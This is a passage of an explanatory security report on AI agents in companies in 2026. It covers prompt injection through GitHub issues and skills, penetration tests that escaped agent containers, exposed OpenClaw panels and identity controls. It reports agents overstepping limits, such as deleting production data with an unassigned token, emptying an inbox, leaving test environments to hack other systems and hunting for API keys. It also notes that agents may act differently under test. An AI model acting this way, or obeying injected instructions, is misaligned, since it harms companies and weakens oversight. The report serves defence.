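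The agent erred in using a token that nobody had given it for the task and in guessing that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane says that both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own rules warned against destructive actions. The deletion went through because the token, which had access to the whole account, was in a file the agent could read, and because Railway's API carried out the request immediately.

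### Harm without an attacker

Nobody attacked the agents in these three cases. Wang, Alam and colleagues collected 72 incidents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in which agents of all kinds did real harm. They found no attacker in 62 of them and prompt injection in only two. The most common harm was data loss, in 32 incidents. Victims notice a missing database much sooner than a stolen copy of one, so attacks probably make up a larger share of all incidents than of these 72.

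The researchers then rebuilt 96 incidents, including some that had only been demonstrations, and ran five models from four vendors on them. The models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions. When the researchers removed the hazard reported as the cause, the rate fell to 1% or less. Depending on the model, harm occurred in 20% to 31% of sessions without an attacker, 0% to 28% of those with injected instructions, and 49% to 73% of those with malicious or altered tools and packages.

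Better models help somewhat. On a subset of 63 rebuilt cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was tested separately, caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. Filters for prompt injection help very little with these errors, because they look for hostile text, and a mistake such as connecting a test suite to the wrong database involves none.

Wang, Alam and colleagues reduced the harm by following each tool result with a warning that named the danger, for example that the tests would wipe the production database. But a company that already knew this could fix the tests instead. Asking a user to confirm actions eliminated the harm in the cases where they tried it, but their simulated user approved only what the task called for. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment were much less reliable.

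OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed that agents left their test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies.

### From a public issue to a privileged token

Some backend agents read text that anyone can submit. Software teams use pipelines, which are automated sequences of jobs, to test code, review changes and publish releases. On GitHub, strangers can submit issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes) to a public project, and many teams now have an agent read these first.

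Suppose the bookkeeping company publishes a free library for formatting invoices. A stranger files an issue, which starts a pipeline job. The job copies the issue's title and text into the prompt of an agent that chooses a label, such as "bug". The agent has a GitHub token that can change the project, and it may also be able to run commands. If the issue contains instructions and the agent follows them, it acts with that token's permissions. The stranger doesn't need to see the token or have any rights in the project.

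*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also describes a less direct route, in which an attacker influences the agent's answer and an ordinary script then acts on it. The paper's example comes from OpenAI's Codex project, where one job asked the agent for labels and a later job applied whatever labels the agent returned. That script could only change labels, but one that merged code or published a release based on the agent's answer would give an attacker far more power.

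Researchers scanned 13,392 pipeline files that use AI and found 496 flaws that they judged exploitable under their assumptions, so at most about 4% of the files had one. They reported 187 of the flaws to project maintainers, 26 of whom replied. By the time of publication, maintainers had accepted or fixed the flaw in 24 cases. The researchers also examined 1,033 ready-made AI components for such pipelines, and only 21 offered explicit control over who could trigger them.

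In at least one attack, known as Clinejection, an outsider's text led to a software release. According to a summary by Wang, Hou and colleagues, instructions in an issue steered an agent, and the attacker used that foothold to tamper with saved build files that a separate release job later reused. This made it possible to publish an unauthorised package. The agent that read issues didn't need permission to publish, because it could influence a job that had it.

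Prompt injection attempts against coding agents still seem to be rare. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text aimed at AI, and found 43 attacks. More than half targeted agents that maintainers themselves use to sort issues, review code or run pipelines. One, from July 2026, tried to get an agent in Google's Gemini CLI project to copy its GitHub token to a place where a later step might reveal it.

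When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. After they removed the hidden comments from the text, no model carried out any. Their count is a minimum because it leaves out attacks written in plain view. A low number of attempts is only partly reassuring for a widely used package, since one successful attack on its release job can reach everyone who installs it.

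### Tests of two company products

Private company software isn't always safer than public projects, even though it usually goes through stricter review. Eykholt, Kirat and their colleagues at IBM Research give two examples in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). In 2025, they ran penetration tests, in which authorised testers try to break in, on two proprietary agent products, which they don't name.

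The first product helps developers fix bugs in GitHub projects. When a developer adds a special tag to an issue, agents read the issue and a copy of the code, then suggest where the bug is. Other agents can then write a fix, which a developer reviews. The testers had the product's source code and a separate copy of the service, and they considered what a stranger could do just by writing an issue.

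When an issue's error message didn't match the code, the assistant often treated the issue as correct. A stranger could therefore influence the fix by reporting an invented error. The stranger's instructions could be in text that GitHub doesn't display, so the developer who added the tag wouldn't see them. The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, but some approved commands can start other programs, and the filter blocked only some of the ways to do that.

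The testers used this gap to take control of the container, the supposedly isolated environment in which the assistant ran. From there they could connect to their own server on the internet and reach cloud storage that held copies of other projects using the product. One hostile issue could therefore expose code from those projects as well as the one that received it.

The second product lets customers build chat agents and add tools written in Python. It was designed to run customers' code, so the testers checked whether that code could reach beyond the customer's own agent. The model identified one of their requests as potentially unsafe but still wrote and ran the code. A stricter model would have made little difference, because a debugging page let customers run their own tools without the model.

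The testers found security certificates and the addresses of internal services inside that container. Some files also remained after a session ended, so one customer might have found another's data. As with the first product, nothing restricted outbound connections.

Eykholt and colleagues then asked the developers what protection they had relied on. The first product's team argued that a developer who tags an issue consents to everything the agent does. The team had also trusted the command filter and the company's existing cloud monitoring, but the monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service. The products also did not always log the agent's steps, so an attack would have been harder to reconstruct.

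The two tests suggest that stricter review doesn't reliably catch these faults, but both were run by one team and can't show how common the faults are. Most of the missing protections, such as isolation and limits on outbound traffic, are standard for any server that runs untrusted code and would have reduced the damage no matter what the model did.

### Exposed model servers and workflow tools

An attacker may be able to attack the software around an agent directly, without going through the agent. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of such software that companies run themselves. Model servers, such as Ollama and vLLM, run a language model on the company's own hardware. Workflow tools, such as Dify and ComfyUI, let people assemble AI applications from ready-made steps. Gateway libraries pass an application's requests to several model providers.

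The risks are mostly familiar. If an engineer puts a model server on the internet without a password, strangers can use its expensive processors or copy and corrupt its models. Some workflow tools can run code, so leaving one open may let an attacker control the whole machine. A web server that publishes a settings file by mistake can reveal the company's API keys. A compromised gateway library puts malicious code in the path of every request.

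Ordinary security scanners often miss these problems. Many don't recognise such new software or can't interpret its version numbers. For instance, releases of the model runner llama.cpp have labels such as "b7824", which a scanner can't easily compare with a range of vulnerable versions.

Yang and colleagues at Tencent built AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner with 1,443 vulnerability rules for 75 components. They acknowledge that these numbers describe its scope, not its effectiveness. The detection rates they publish are for another part of the framework, which inspects skills, the packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent. Across nine models used for the inspection, it caught 95% to 99.7% of the bad skills in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 1% to 19% of the harmless ones. These results don't measure how well the scanner finds open servers, and they don't report how many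 companies have left one exposed. A company can at least scan its own internet addresses for open servers, then take any it finds off the public network or require a login.

### Controls for backend agents

Each backend agent needs its own workload identity, with only the rights its job requires. If an agent that checks payments at 2 a.m. shares a cloud role with the system that deploys software, it can delete servers too, and engineers can't tell from the logs which of the two acted. A separate identity also lets engineers shut off one agent while the others keep running. Cloud platforms can issue short-lived credentials to such an identity when the agent starts work, so no permanent token has to be kept in a file where an agent could find it.

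In software pipelines, the job in which an agent reads public issues should not be able to change the project or the files that other jobs reuse. A second job can apply the agent's answer after ordinary code checks that it is valid, for example that it is one of six permitted labels.

Test and production rights must be separate in practice as well as in name. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent working there could read a token that gave access to production. Engineers can check for this by logging in as the staging agent and trying to read, change and delete a dummy production record. All three attempts should fail. Engineers should also search everything the agent can read for other credentials.

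Limits on outbound connections would have stopped the IBM testers from connecting the container to their own server. They do less against misuse of a service the agent has to reach. An agent that deploys to Railway needs to contact Railway, so either the token or Railway's own rules have to limit deletions.

Someone other than the person who started the agent should approve any action that can't be undone. The approver needs to see exactly what the agent would delete or pay, and whether the action affects production. The system that holds the data should enforce the approval, because an agent with a powerful token can bypass an approval prompt in its own harness. Tagging an issue doesn't count as approval, since the developer does it before knowing what the agent will do. If nobody is available to approve an action, as may happen at 2 a.m., the agent should leave it in a queue until morning.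 Where waiting isn't practical, a recovery period like Railway's 48 hours gives people time to notice a mistake.

Backups should be in a separate account that the agent's identity can't reach. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Of the cases where reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved total or partial permanent loss. Engineers also need to practise restoring backups so that they know how recent the copy is and what it leaves out. Replit warns in its current documentation that restoring a database doesn't restore the application's code, which customers have to roll back separately to the same moment.

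Unattended agents also need limits on spending and repetition. Suppose the support agent answers every new message on a ticket, and the ticket system counts the agent's own answer as a new message. If this starts at 6 p.m. on a Friday and repeats every minute, the customer will have 3,780 replies by 9 a.m. on Monday, and the company will have spent €1,890 at €0.50 a run. A cap of five runs per ticket per day would end the loop within minutes, and a daily budget would stop loops that spread across many tickets.

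Payments need a further safeguard, because an agent might pay a supplier and crash before recording the payment. On its next run, the agent would find the invoice still open and pay it again. If every payment carries the invoice's unique reference, the payment system can reject the duplicate.

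## Agents on devices the company does not control, from January 2026

A company can usually stop a backend agent because it owns or rents the server. It can't do the same for an agent running on an employee's home computer or phone, a contractor's laptop, or a $5-a-month cloud server that someone in marketing pays for with a personal card.

Employees were already using chatbots outside company control. Akamai (2026), a cloud and security company, reported in September that 47% of workplace chatbot interactions went through unmonitored personal accounts and that more than 6% of conversations contained sensitive data. Those chatbots received only what someone typed, pasted or uploaded, whereas a personal agent can have a standing connection to work email, files and chat, so it can also read messages that arrive later and act on them.

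### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw drew attention to this problem in January 2026. Peter Steinberger released it in late 2025 as Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot on 27 January after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and renamed it OpenClaw within days. People talk to it through chat apps they already use. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than twenty such channels, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Microsoft Teams.

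Suppose the clerk at the bookkeeping company has OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home, connected to the work mailbox. On the train, the clerk asks it over Telegram whether a supplier has replied about an invoice. A program on the Mac called the gateway acts as the harness, according to Eykholt and colleagues, who reviewed OpenClaw's code from February 2026. The gateway receives the message, adds the chat history and skills, searches the mailbox at the model's request and sends back the answer.

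The supplier's email has gone to a model provider under the clerk's personal account, and part of it has gone through Telegram. A copy may remain on the Mac. The company's mail server may have recorded only that an authorised application ran a search.

OpenClaw stores its settings and past conversations on the device so it can remember earlier tasks. Ying and colleagues say it often keeps API keys in unencrypted files. Its phone apps can give it access to the camera, location and screen. It can also start work without a message from its owner, through a feature that *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) calls a "Heartbeat Engine".

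OpenClaw requires a pairing code from strangers who message it, and it can run tools in a sandbox. But the owner's main session has no sandbox by default, and OpenClaw typically runs with all of its owner's rights on the computer. Eykholt and colleagues warn that a hidden instruction in a file or web page could, in theory, make OpenClaw rewrite its own settings and turn off its protections. They also think the permission rules are complicated enough that users will make mistakes.

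Some failures don't involve an attacker. In February, one user ran to a Mac mini when an agent emptied their inbox. According to Ying and colleagues, the conversation had grown too long for the model, so the software shortened it and dropped the instruction not to delete emails.

OpenClaw has since improved. The security company Trail of Bits found 24 flaws, none of them critical, and its developers fixed all that needed action, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). Version 2.0, released in August, added a protected store for credentials and a sandbox for untrusted code. However, the store doesn't encrypt them and the sandbox is off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026).

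### Malicious skills

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* reports that ClawHub, the official marketplace for OpenClaw skills, had more than 56,000 of these add-on packages by mid-2026. When a request does not make clear which skill it refers to, OpenClaw searches ClawHub and takes the top result, so an attacker may only need to publish a skill under the right name.

The clerk might install a skill that sorts expense receipts and also copies every key stored on the Mac. If those keys include the token for the work mailbox, an attacker can read the company's email without breaking into its network.

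The security company Koi reported 341 malicious skills in early 2026, in research that the SANS Internet Storm Center shared. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported more in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, including two that installed data-stealing malware on Macs. OpenClaw checks skills with the malware scanner VirusTotal, according to Eykholt and colleagues. The scanner can catch known malware, but it may not recognise harmful instructions that a skill gives in plain English.

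### Counting exposed control panels

OpenClaw's owner manages it through a web page called the control panel. By default, only the computer running OpenClaw can open this page, according to *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a study by the internet-scanning company Censys. Techzine, citing the security company SecurityScorecard, instead reports that the default opens the panel to every network. Censys' version fits better with Bitsight's account of the installation, in which users choose how widely to open the panel.

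Cruz explains in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, written for Bitsight, another security company, that many users wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they rented a cheap cloud server and opened the panel to the internet. OpenClaw required a password or token but accepted the single letter "a". Other users put a reverse proxy, which passes requests along, in front of the panel. OpenClaw then mistook outside requests for local ones, which could leave the panel without a login.

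Anyone who gets into the panel can give the agent orders. Cruz asked a test installation for its configuration file, which did not contain the Anthropic key. When Cruz tried again, the agent searched the computer until it found the key. Attackers were already looking for such panels. A decoy server that Cruz mentions received its first probes within minutes, and the more skilled attackers bypassed the model and sent commands straight to the gateway.

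The early scans measured different things. Censys searched for pages titled with either of the two older names, so its count for 31 January missed panels that already used the name OpenClaw. Most of the panels it found required a token. Bitsight scanned only OpenClaw's usual port each day and added up all the distinct instances it saw, so its total includes instances that were online for just one day and leaves out any on other ports.

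SecurityScorecard's count grew while its researchers were working. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives an early count of 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses, some of which hosted more than one. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* gives a later count of 42,900 addresses, with 15,200 instances vulnerable to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run commands on the machine.

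SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* estimates that 35.4% of exposed OpenClaw deployments are vulnerable. This figure is 15,200 divided by 42,900, which seems to mix instances with addresses, so the true share may be lower. At least one of the flaws also required the user to click a link. The number of instances linked to earlier breaches is even less certain, since Infosecurity Magazine reports 549 and HEAL Security reports 53,300.

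Later counts rose and then fell. Censys confirmed 63,070 instances on 31 March, according to longform.social, and found 85,478 panels on 7 April, according to Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026). The latest count, more than 54,000, comes from a Censys report with data up to July, which *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) covered in October. The fall doesn't prove that fewer people use OpenClaw, because panels moved behind a private connection also drop out of the count.

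*ASTELD* (2026) cites about 500,000 instances from live checks in late March. Claw Times traces a similar number to a live Censys search. That number is about eight times what Censys confirmed that month, so it probably includes many false matches.

| Date in 2026 | Count | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Panels titled with one of the two older names | Censys |
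| 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Distinct instances seen on the usual port, added up over daily scans | Cruz |
| February | 42,900 | Internet addresses with at least one panel | HEAL Security |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Instances that Censys confirmed | longform.social |
| 7 April | 85,478 | Panels visible to Censys | Help Net Security |
| July | More than 54,000 | Panels visible to Censys | Sabin |

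None of these scans counts affected companies. The address of a cloud server usually doesn't reveal who rents it, and the renter may have connected the agent only to a private calendar. Cruz matched instances to industries and found some in healthcare, finance, government and insurance, but doesn't say how many companies were involved. The largest group, technology, includes the hosting providers.

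The scans also miss the clerk's Mac mini, because it connects out to Telegram and the mail server but accepts no connections from the internet. Such a machine can still be attacked. Until a fix on 29 January, an attacker could send an OpenClaw user a link that made the user's own browser send the attacker the agent's login token.

### What OpenClaw users report

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied the problems that users and developers describe in public. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and had two language models pick out possible security reports. The models agreed on 1,218 posts, of which human reviewers kept 162. The reviewers also kept 180 of the 358 issues tagged as security-related in OpenClaw's GitHub project. They then labelled each report using a standard list of software weaknesses,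 assigning 521 labels of 59 types in total.

Access problems, such as open panels and agents with too many permissions, made up 35% of the labels. Exposure of sensitive data made up 18%, injection 17%, and unsafe execution, which includes malicious skills, 12%. One user complained that OpenClaw had sent Discord and Instagram messages without permission. Another user's agent got stuck in a loop overnight and in six hours used about two million tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

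These are reports rather than confirmed flaws, and a single post can receive several labels. For example, one post described an open panel, a disabled sandbox, plain-text credentials and poor logging. The study therefore doesn't show how many installations had a problem or how often anyone was harmed. Akhond and colleagues acknowledge that public posts may leave out company installations and failures that nobody noticed.

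The models may also have missed some security reports. The researchers checked 200 posts that both models had rejected and found none, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of 1%. At that rate, the models would have missed about 240 reports among the roughly 24,000 posts left out, more than the study kept.

Reddit users mostly recommended familiar precautions. Of 543 suggestions in the comments, 27% were about limiting what the agent can access and 17% about isolating it. One commenter gave the agent a GitHub token that could only create pull requests.

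### Isolation and bans

Microsoft's security researchers advised against running OpenClaw on an ordinary personal or work computer, according to Penligent's *The headline is about infrastructure, not autonomy*. They said companies should treat it as untrusted code with lasting credentials. Running it on a separate or virtual machine protects the other files on the clerk's computer, but not the work mailbox if the clerk connects the agent to it.

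China restricted OpenClaw in some workplaces in March 2026. Bank employees had to declare whether they had installed it, and the rules also covered personal phones on company networks, according to longform.social. Meanwhile, some local authorities were subsidising its use. Etay Maor of Cato Networks told VentureBeat that companies should remove any agent without a business justification, according to Claw Times.

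The case for banning OpenClaw at work was strong in early 2026. Steinberger himself wrote that most non-technical people should not install it, and companies had no central console for managing or stopping their employees' copies. As recently as November, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) still warned of major security challenges. A ban also gives employees a clear rule and the company grounds to act when someone breaks it.

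Critics of bans argue that people who find an agent useful will keep using it and stop mentioning it. In August, Akamai (2026) reported that nearly half of companies' AI use bypasses corporate security, and one of its vice-presidents urged security leaders to govern AI instead of trying to block it. Akamai sells products for governing AI. Its figure covers AI use in general rather than personal agents, and it shows that unmonitored use is common but not that bans cause it.

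A company can't check a home computer, so a ban on installing OpenClaw there depends on employees' cooperation. A ban on connecting unapproved agents to company accounts is more practical because the company controls those accounts. Asking employees to declare their agents, as Chinese banks did, can also help if those who do aren't punished. The company can then disconnect the agent and find out what it was doing.

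### Controls for devices outside the company

SecurityScorecard's researchers recommend blocking OpenClaw's usual port on the company network, but this has no effect on a computer at home. The company can act only at the point where that computer accesses company data.

The company's sign-in system can check whether a device is managed before giving it access to email or files. The clerk's login from the Mac mini would then fail. But the clerk might approve an OAuth grant on a work laptop and use the resulting token on the Mac mini, since many services accept a valid token from any device.

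New grants that reach email, files or chat should therefore require an administrator's approval. Administrators should also review existing grants, which a new rule may leave in place. Controlling grants isn't enough by itself either, because OpenClaw can operate a browser. If the clerk can open webmail on the Mac, the agent can read it without a grant.

Short sessions reduce the time an agent can spend in an account. If webmail requires a password and a second proof of identity every eight hours, an agent that relies on the clerk's morning login loses access by evening. But it still has the whole working day, and the Drift attackers needed only about three minutes to copy Cloudflare's support cases. Frequent logins also inconvenience every other employee.

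For people who have to work on their own computers, the company can provide virtual desktops. The applications and files stay on a company server, which sends a picture of the screen to the person's computer. The company can also block downloads and copying. But an agent on that computer may still be able to take screenshots of the virtual desktop and click on it, and OpenClaw's device apps include screen recording.

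Contractors need written terms because the company's staff rules may not apply to them. A freelance accountant might use one agent for six clients, and the agent could mix their data in its memory. The contract can require the accountant to name any agents, keep clients' data separate, report incidents promptly and delete stored data when the work ends. The company can't detect a breach through the contract alone, and the accountant may not know what the agent has saved. For sensitive work, the company can lend the accountant a managed laptop and set the account to expire with the contract.

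Employees have less reason to install their own agent if the company offers a good approved one. People like OpenClaw because they can give it tasks by messaging it from their phone. An approved agent should offer something similar, such as searching the work inbox and drafting replies from a phone, under a company account that keeps records. Some people will still want one assistant for both work and private life. The approved agent also remains vulnerable to prompt injection.

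If the company discovers the clerk's OpenClaw, it should revoke the grant, end all open sessions and then change the password. Changing the password alone may leave the grant working. The company should also replace any passwords or keys in the mailbox. Emails that OpenClaw has already saved will stay on the Mac mini until the clerk deletes them, and the company can't check whether they have.

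## Agents that cross surfaces and the search for common controls, 2026

Companies tend to divide security work by place. One team looks after laptops, another administers business software, and engineers protect the servers. But an attack can pass through all three, and each team may see only a normal-looking login. In spring 2026 an attacker moved this way from a small AI company into Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, and then to the data of Vercel's customers.

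### From an AI tool to Vercel's customers

The attack began at Context.ai. Vercel was not a customer, but one of its employees used Context.ai's AI tool. The security company Trend Micro traces the attack to about February, when password-stealing malware infected Context.ai. In March, Context.ai found and blocked an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment, according to The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026). It later learned that the intruder had probably also taken some consumer users' OAuth tokens, and that someone had apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, which holds email and documents.

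According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached an internal environment and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs. Vercel calls the stolen variables "non-sensitive", meaning that nobody had marked them as sensitive. They could still include database passwords and API keys, and Vercel told customers to replace any such secrets.

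| Step | What the attacker gained | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Malware infects Context.ai | A way into Context.ai's systems | Context.ai's security team |
| The attacker copies OAuth tokens | Access to users' Google accounts | Context.ai, by protecting the tokens or revoking them all when it found the intruder |
| The attacker uses a token at Vercel | The employee's Workspace account | Vercel's Workspace administrators, by requiring approval for new applications |
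| The attacker enters the employee's Vercel account | The employee's rights inside Vercel | Vercel's identity team, with a login check that doesn't rely on the Google account |
| The attacker moves to an internal environment | Systems that could read customers' settings | Vercel's engineers, by limiting what one employee's account can reach |
| The attacker decrypts the variables | Customers' keys and passwords | Vercel's product team, with safer defaults, and customers, by marking secrets as sensitive |

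The last column is an inference, because Vercel's bulletin doesn't name the controls that failed. It also doesn't explain how the attacker turned access through one application into control of the whole Workspace account.

The attack crossed four of the five surfaces. It started in an account that Vercel didn't manage, then passed through business software and internal systems to the product Vercel sells. It could also have reached developers' laptops if the attacker had tampered with the npm packages that Vercel publishes, but Vercel and four other companies checked and found no sign of tampering. As in the Drift theft, the attacker used an AI application's token and didn't need to fool an agent.

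Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, six months after disclosing it. It also published the identifier of Context.ai's Google application, which had hundreds of users across many organisations, so that other administrators could look for it.

### Cowork moves to the cloud

An approved agent can also change surfaces when its vendor redesigns it. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide* said Cowork ran on each user's machine. By October, sessions ran on Anthropic's servers by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. On the Pro and Max plans for individuals, only tasks started on a device before 6 October still run there. Companies with existing desktop installations can keep local sessions, and on Enterprise plans an owner has to enable the cloud version.

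The change lets an employee start a task on a laptop and continue it on a phone. Scheduled tasks can also run with the laptop closed, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*.

Moving an agent's work to the cloud also moves some of the risk off the employee's laptop. In a cloud session, the agent's loop and the code it writes run in a temporary sandbox that Anthropic destroys afterwards. If the agent installs a malicious package, the package runs on Anthropic's machine, away from the keys on the employee's laptop. By default, the package can't reach the company's private network. The sandbox holds only tokens that expire within hours, and the tokens for connected services such as email stay outside it.

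A cloud session can still send requests through the desktop app to use the employee's browser or read files in folders the employee has connected. Those files then go to Anthropic's servers. Prompt injection is also possible wherever the agent runs.

Endpoint detection tools, which watch what programs do on a company's computers, can't observe a cloud session. This matters less for code the agent writes, because the tools couldn't see inside the local virtual machine either. But the agent's loop used to run directly on the laptop, where the tools had a chance of noticing which files it opened and which addresses it contacted. Closing the laptop also no longer stops the agent.

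In return, the company gets better records from the vendor. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* warned that Cowork activity was missing from audit logs and from the Compliance API, through which companies retrieve records. By October the Compliance API captured it. Owners can also turn off cloud sessions, limit the addresses those sessions contact and require trusted devices. But these are Anthropic's records and settings, so a company investigating an incident has to rely more on its vendor. Cowork has in effect moved from managed computers to business software, so a company that made its laptop team responsible for it in April may now have the wrong team in charge.

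Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes how developers who build agents on its platform can also run the agent's code inside their company's own boundary. A separate feature, MCP tunnels, lets an agent in Anthropic's cloud reach private MCP servers on the company's network. A company therefore can't tell what an agent can reach just from where its code runs.

### Two views of how much autonomy to allow

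In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It covers five groups of risk:

- *Privilege.* An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its identity. For example, an attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent could use that agent's rights to approve payments.
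- *Design and configuration.* A system might check an agent's permissions only at start-up and keep relying on the old answer.
- *Behaviour.* An agent told to maximise a system's running time might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- *Structure.* Agents and tools that depend on one another spread errors, as when one agent invents a result and the next accepts it as true.
- *Accountability.* Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs don't show which one caused it.

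The agencies advise companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They doubt that anyone can yet test agents reliably. Small changes in wording can alter a test's result, tests cover only some of the conditions an agent will meet, and agents may behave differently when being tested. Until methods and standards improve, the agencies want companies to prioritize containment and reversibility over efficiency. They also suggest that companies consider whether a simpler tool could do the job, or whether the job is worth doing.

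OpenAI's August guide accepts that agents make mistakes and can be manipulated by attackers, but it expects companies to give agents more autonomy over time. OpenAI argues that a company can rely on enforced limits instead of the agent's judgement. In its example, a coding agent is fixing a bug when it reads hostile text telling it to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The repository's rules block the unsafe changes, and the agent doesn't have permission to merge its own code. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the harm doesn't reach production. As the company gathers evidence that the limits work, it can widen the agent's access. OpenAI, too, worries that strict controls drive employees to less governed tools.

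OpenAI profits when companies use more agents, while security agencies are likely to get more blame for a breach than credit for productivity, but these incentives don't show which side is right. OpenAI's argument is strongest where harm depends on a single identifiable action, such as merging code or sending a payment, because the system that carries out the action can block it. The argument is weaker where harm comes from a series of permitted actions. For example, an agent might read a confidential budget, summarise it and save the summary in a widely shared folder without breaking any rule.

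Companies that already run high-impact agents would have to withdraw many of them to follow the agencies' advice literally and use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A coding agent reads private source code and an invoice agent reads bank details, so both tasks are sensitive even if the agents can't change anything. The agencies note that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence. They also recommend that companies require human approval, on top of agreement among several agents, for high-stakes actions, a control they wouldn't need if they used agents only for low-risk tasks.

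These companies can still reduce what an agent completes alone. The invoice agent could go on matching invoices to orders while an employee releases each payment. After a few months without serious errors, the company might let it pay small bills from existing suppliers. The agencies and OpenAI both support expanding an agent's authority gradually, and they differ mainly on when to do it. The agencies want better tests and standards first, whereas OpenAI would let a company act on its own evidence. The agencies' caution makes sense for a power network, where a mistake could endanger people. OpenAI's approach seems reasonable for a bookkeeping company with a tested cap on payments.

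### One payment through the common controls

If the clerk asks the company's agent to pay the €4,200 invoice, the same basic checks can apply wherever the agent runs. OpenAI's guide describes most of them, and *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build many of them from existing identity standards.

The company first needs an inventory that lists the agent, its owner (here, perhaps the head of accounts), its purpose, the systems it can use, and the actions it can take. The Five Eyes agencies recommend refusing access to any agent not on the list and regularly comparing the list with the agents actually running.

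The clerk signs in through the company's usual login, preferably with a passkey, which is hard to steal through a fake website. The agent never receives the clerk's password.

The program running the agent proves its identity separately. The company's identity system can check that the program is the expected software running in the expected place before issuing it a short-lived credential. Kasselman and colleagues insist that the model must never have access to the credential.

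The agent then obtains a short-lived credential for this task. It names both the clerk and the agent, and it works only for certain actions in the payment system. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a rule for how much authority such a credential should carry. If the person and each agent in a chain hold the sets of permissions *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ, the last agent may use only

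*A* = *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ

excluding any permissions that have expired. If the clerk can pay up to €5,000 and can't open payroll, the agent gets the same limits when it works for the clerk, even if it could pay €10,000 and read payroll for someone else. Under this rule, the finance manager's expenses agent would not have shown payroll to 500 colleagues.

The request then passes through a gateway, a program that checks whether each action fits the task. Next, the payment system independently checks the credential, the amount and the supplier's account. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. A check in the payment system still works if an attacker bypasses the gateway.

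If the payment needs approval, the company's authorisation server can send a request to a manager's phone. Kasselman and colleagues argue that a click in the agent's own window isn't enough, because the server has to turn the approval into a permission that other systems can verify. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for phone approvals doesn't fit well when an agent needs approval partway through a task.

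Several smaller programs inside the payment system may handle the request. The system can exchange the agent's credential for a *transaction token* that is valid only for this payment, so a thief who found the token in a log couldn't use it to change the amount from €4,200 to €42,000.

Finally, the systems record the clerk, the agent, the task, the requested action, the decision and the result. A shared reference number connects the entries, which is essential when the agent runs on a vendor's systems and the payment system belongs to the company. The record should distinguish a blocked attempt from a completed payment. OpenAI advises against keeping every prompt and document.

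An invoice for goods that never arrived could still pass every check. The company would need someone, or another system, to confirm the delivery.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

If something goes wrong, the company has to stop the agent's work and revoke its access as separate steps. OpenAI notes that ending a task may leave valid tokens with other services, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

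Suppose the company shuts down the invoice agent at 10:00, but the agent's payment token is valid until 11:00. Anyone who copied the token can use it for another hour. If the company instead revokes the token but leaves the agent running, a payment that the bank has already accepted may still go through. The agent may also hold a separate token for email, or have passed part of the job to a second agent.

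Revocation can take time to reach every system. Some services check a token with the server that issued it, so they can detect a revocation at once. Others read the permissions from the token itself and check its digital signature, so they may accept a revoked token until it expires unless they receive an alert. Kasselman and colleagues suggest a standard way for systems to send each other such alerts, but it helps only if the vendor's systems receive them and act on them.

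The Context.ai intrusion shows that blocking an intruder doesn't cancel the tokens the intruder has already copied. A company can rehearse stopping an agent and revoking its access by doing both to a harmless agent, then trying each of its old tokens.

### What is agreed and what remains untested

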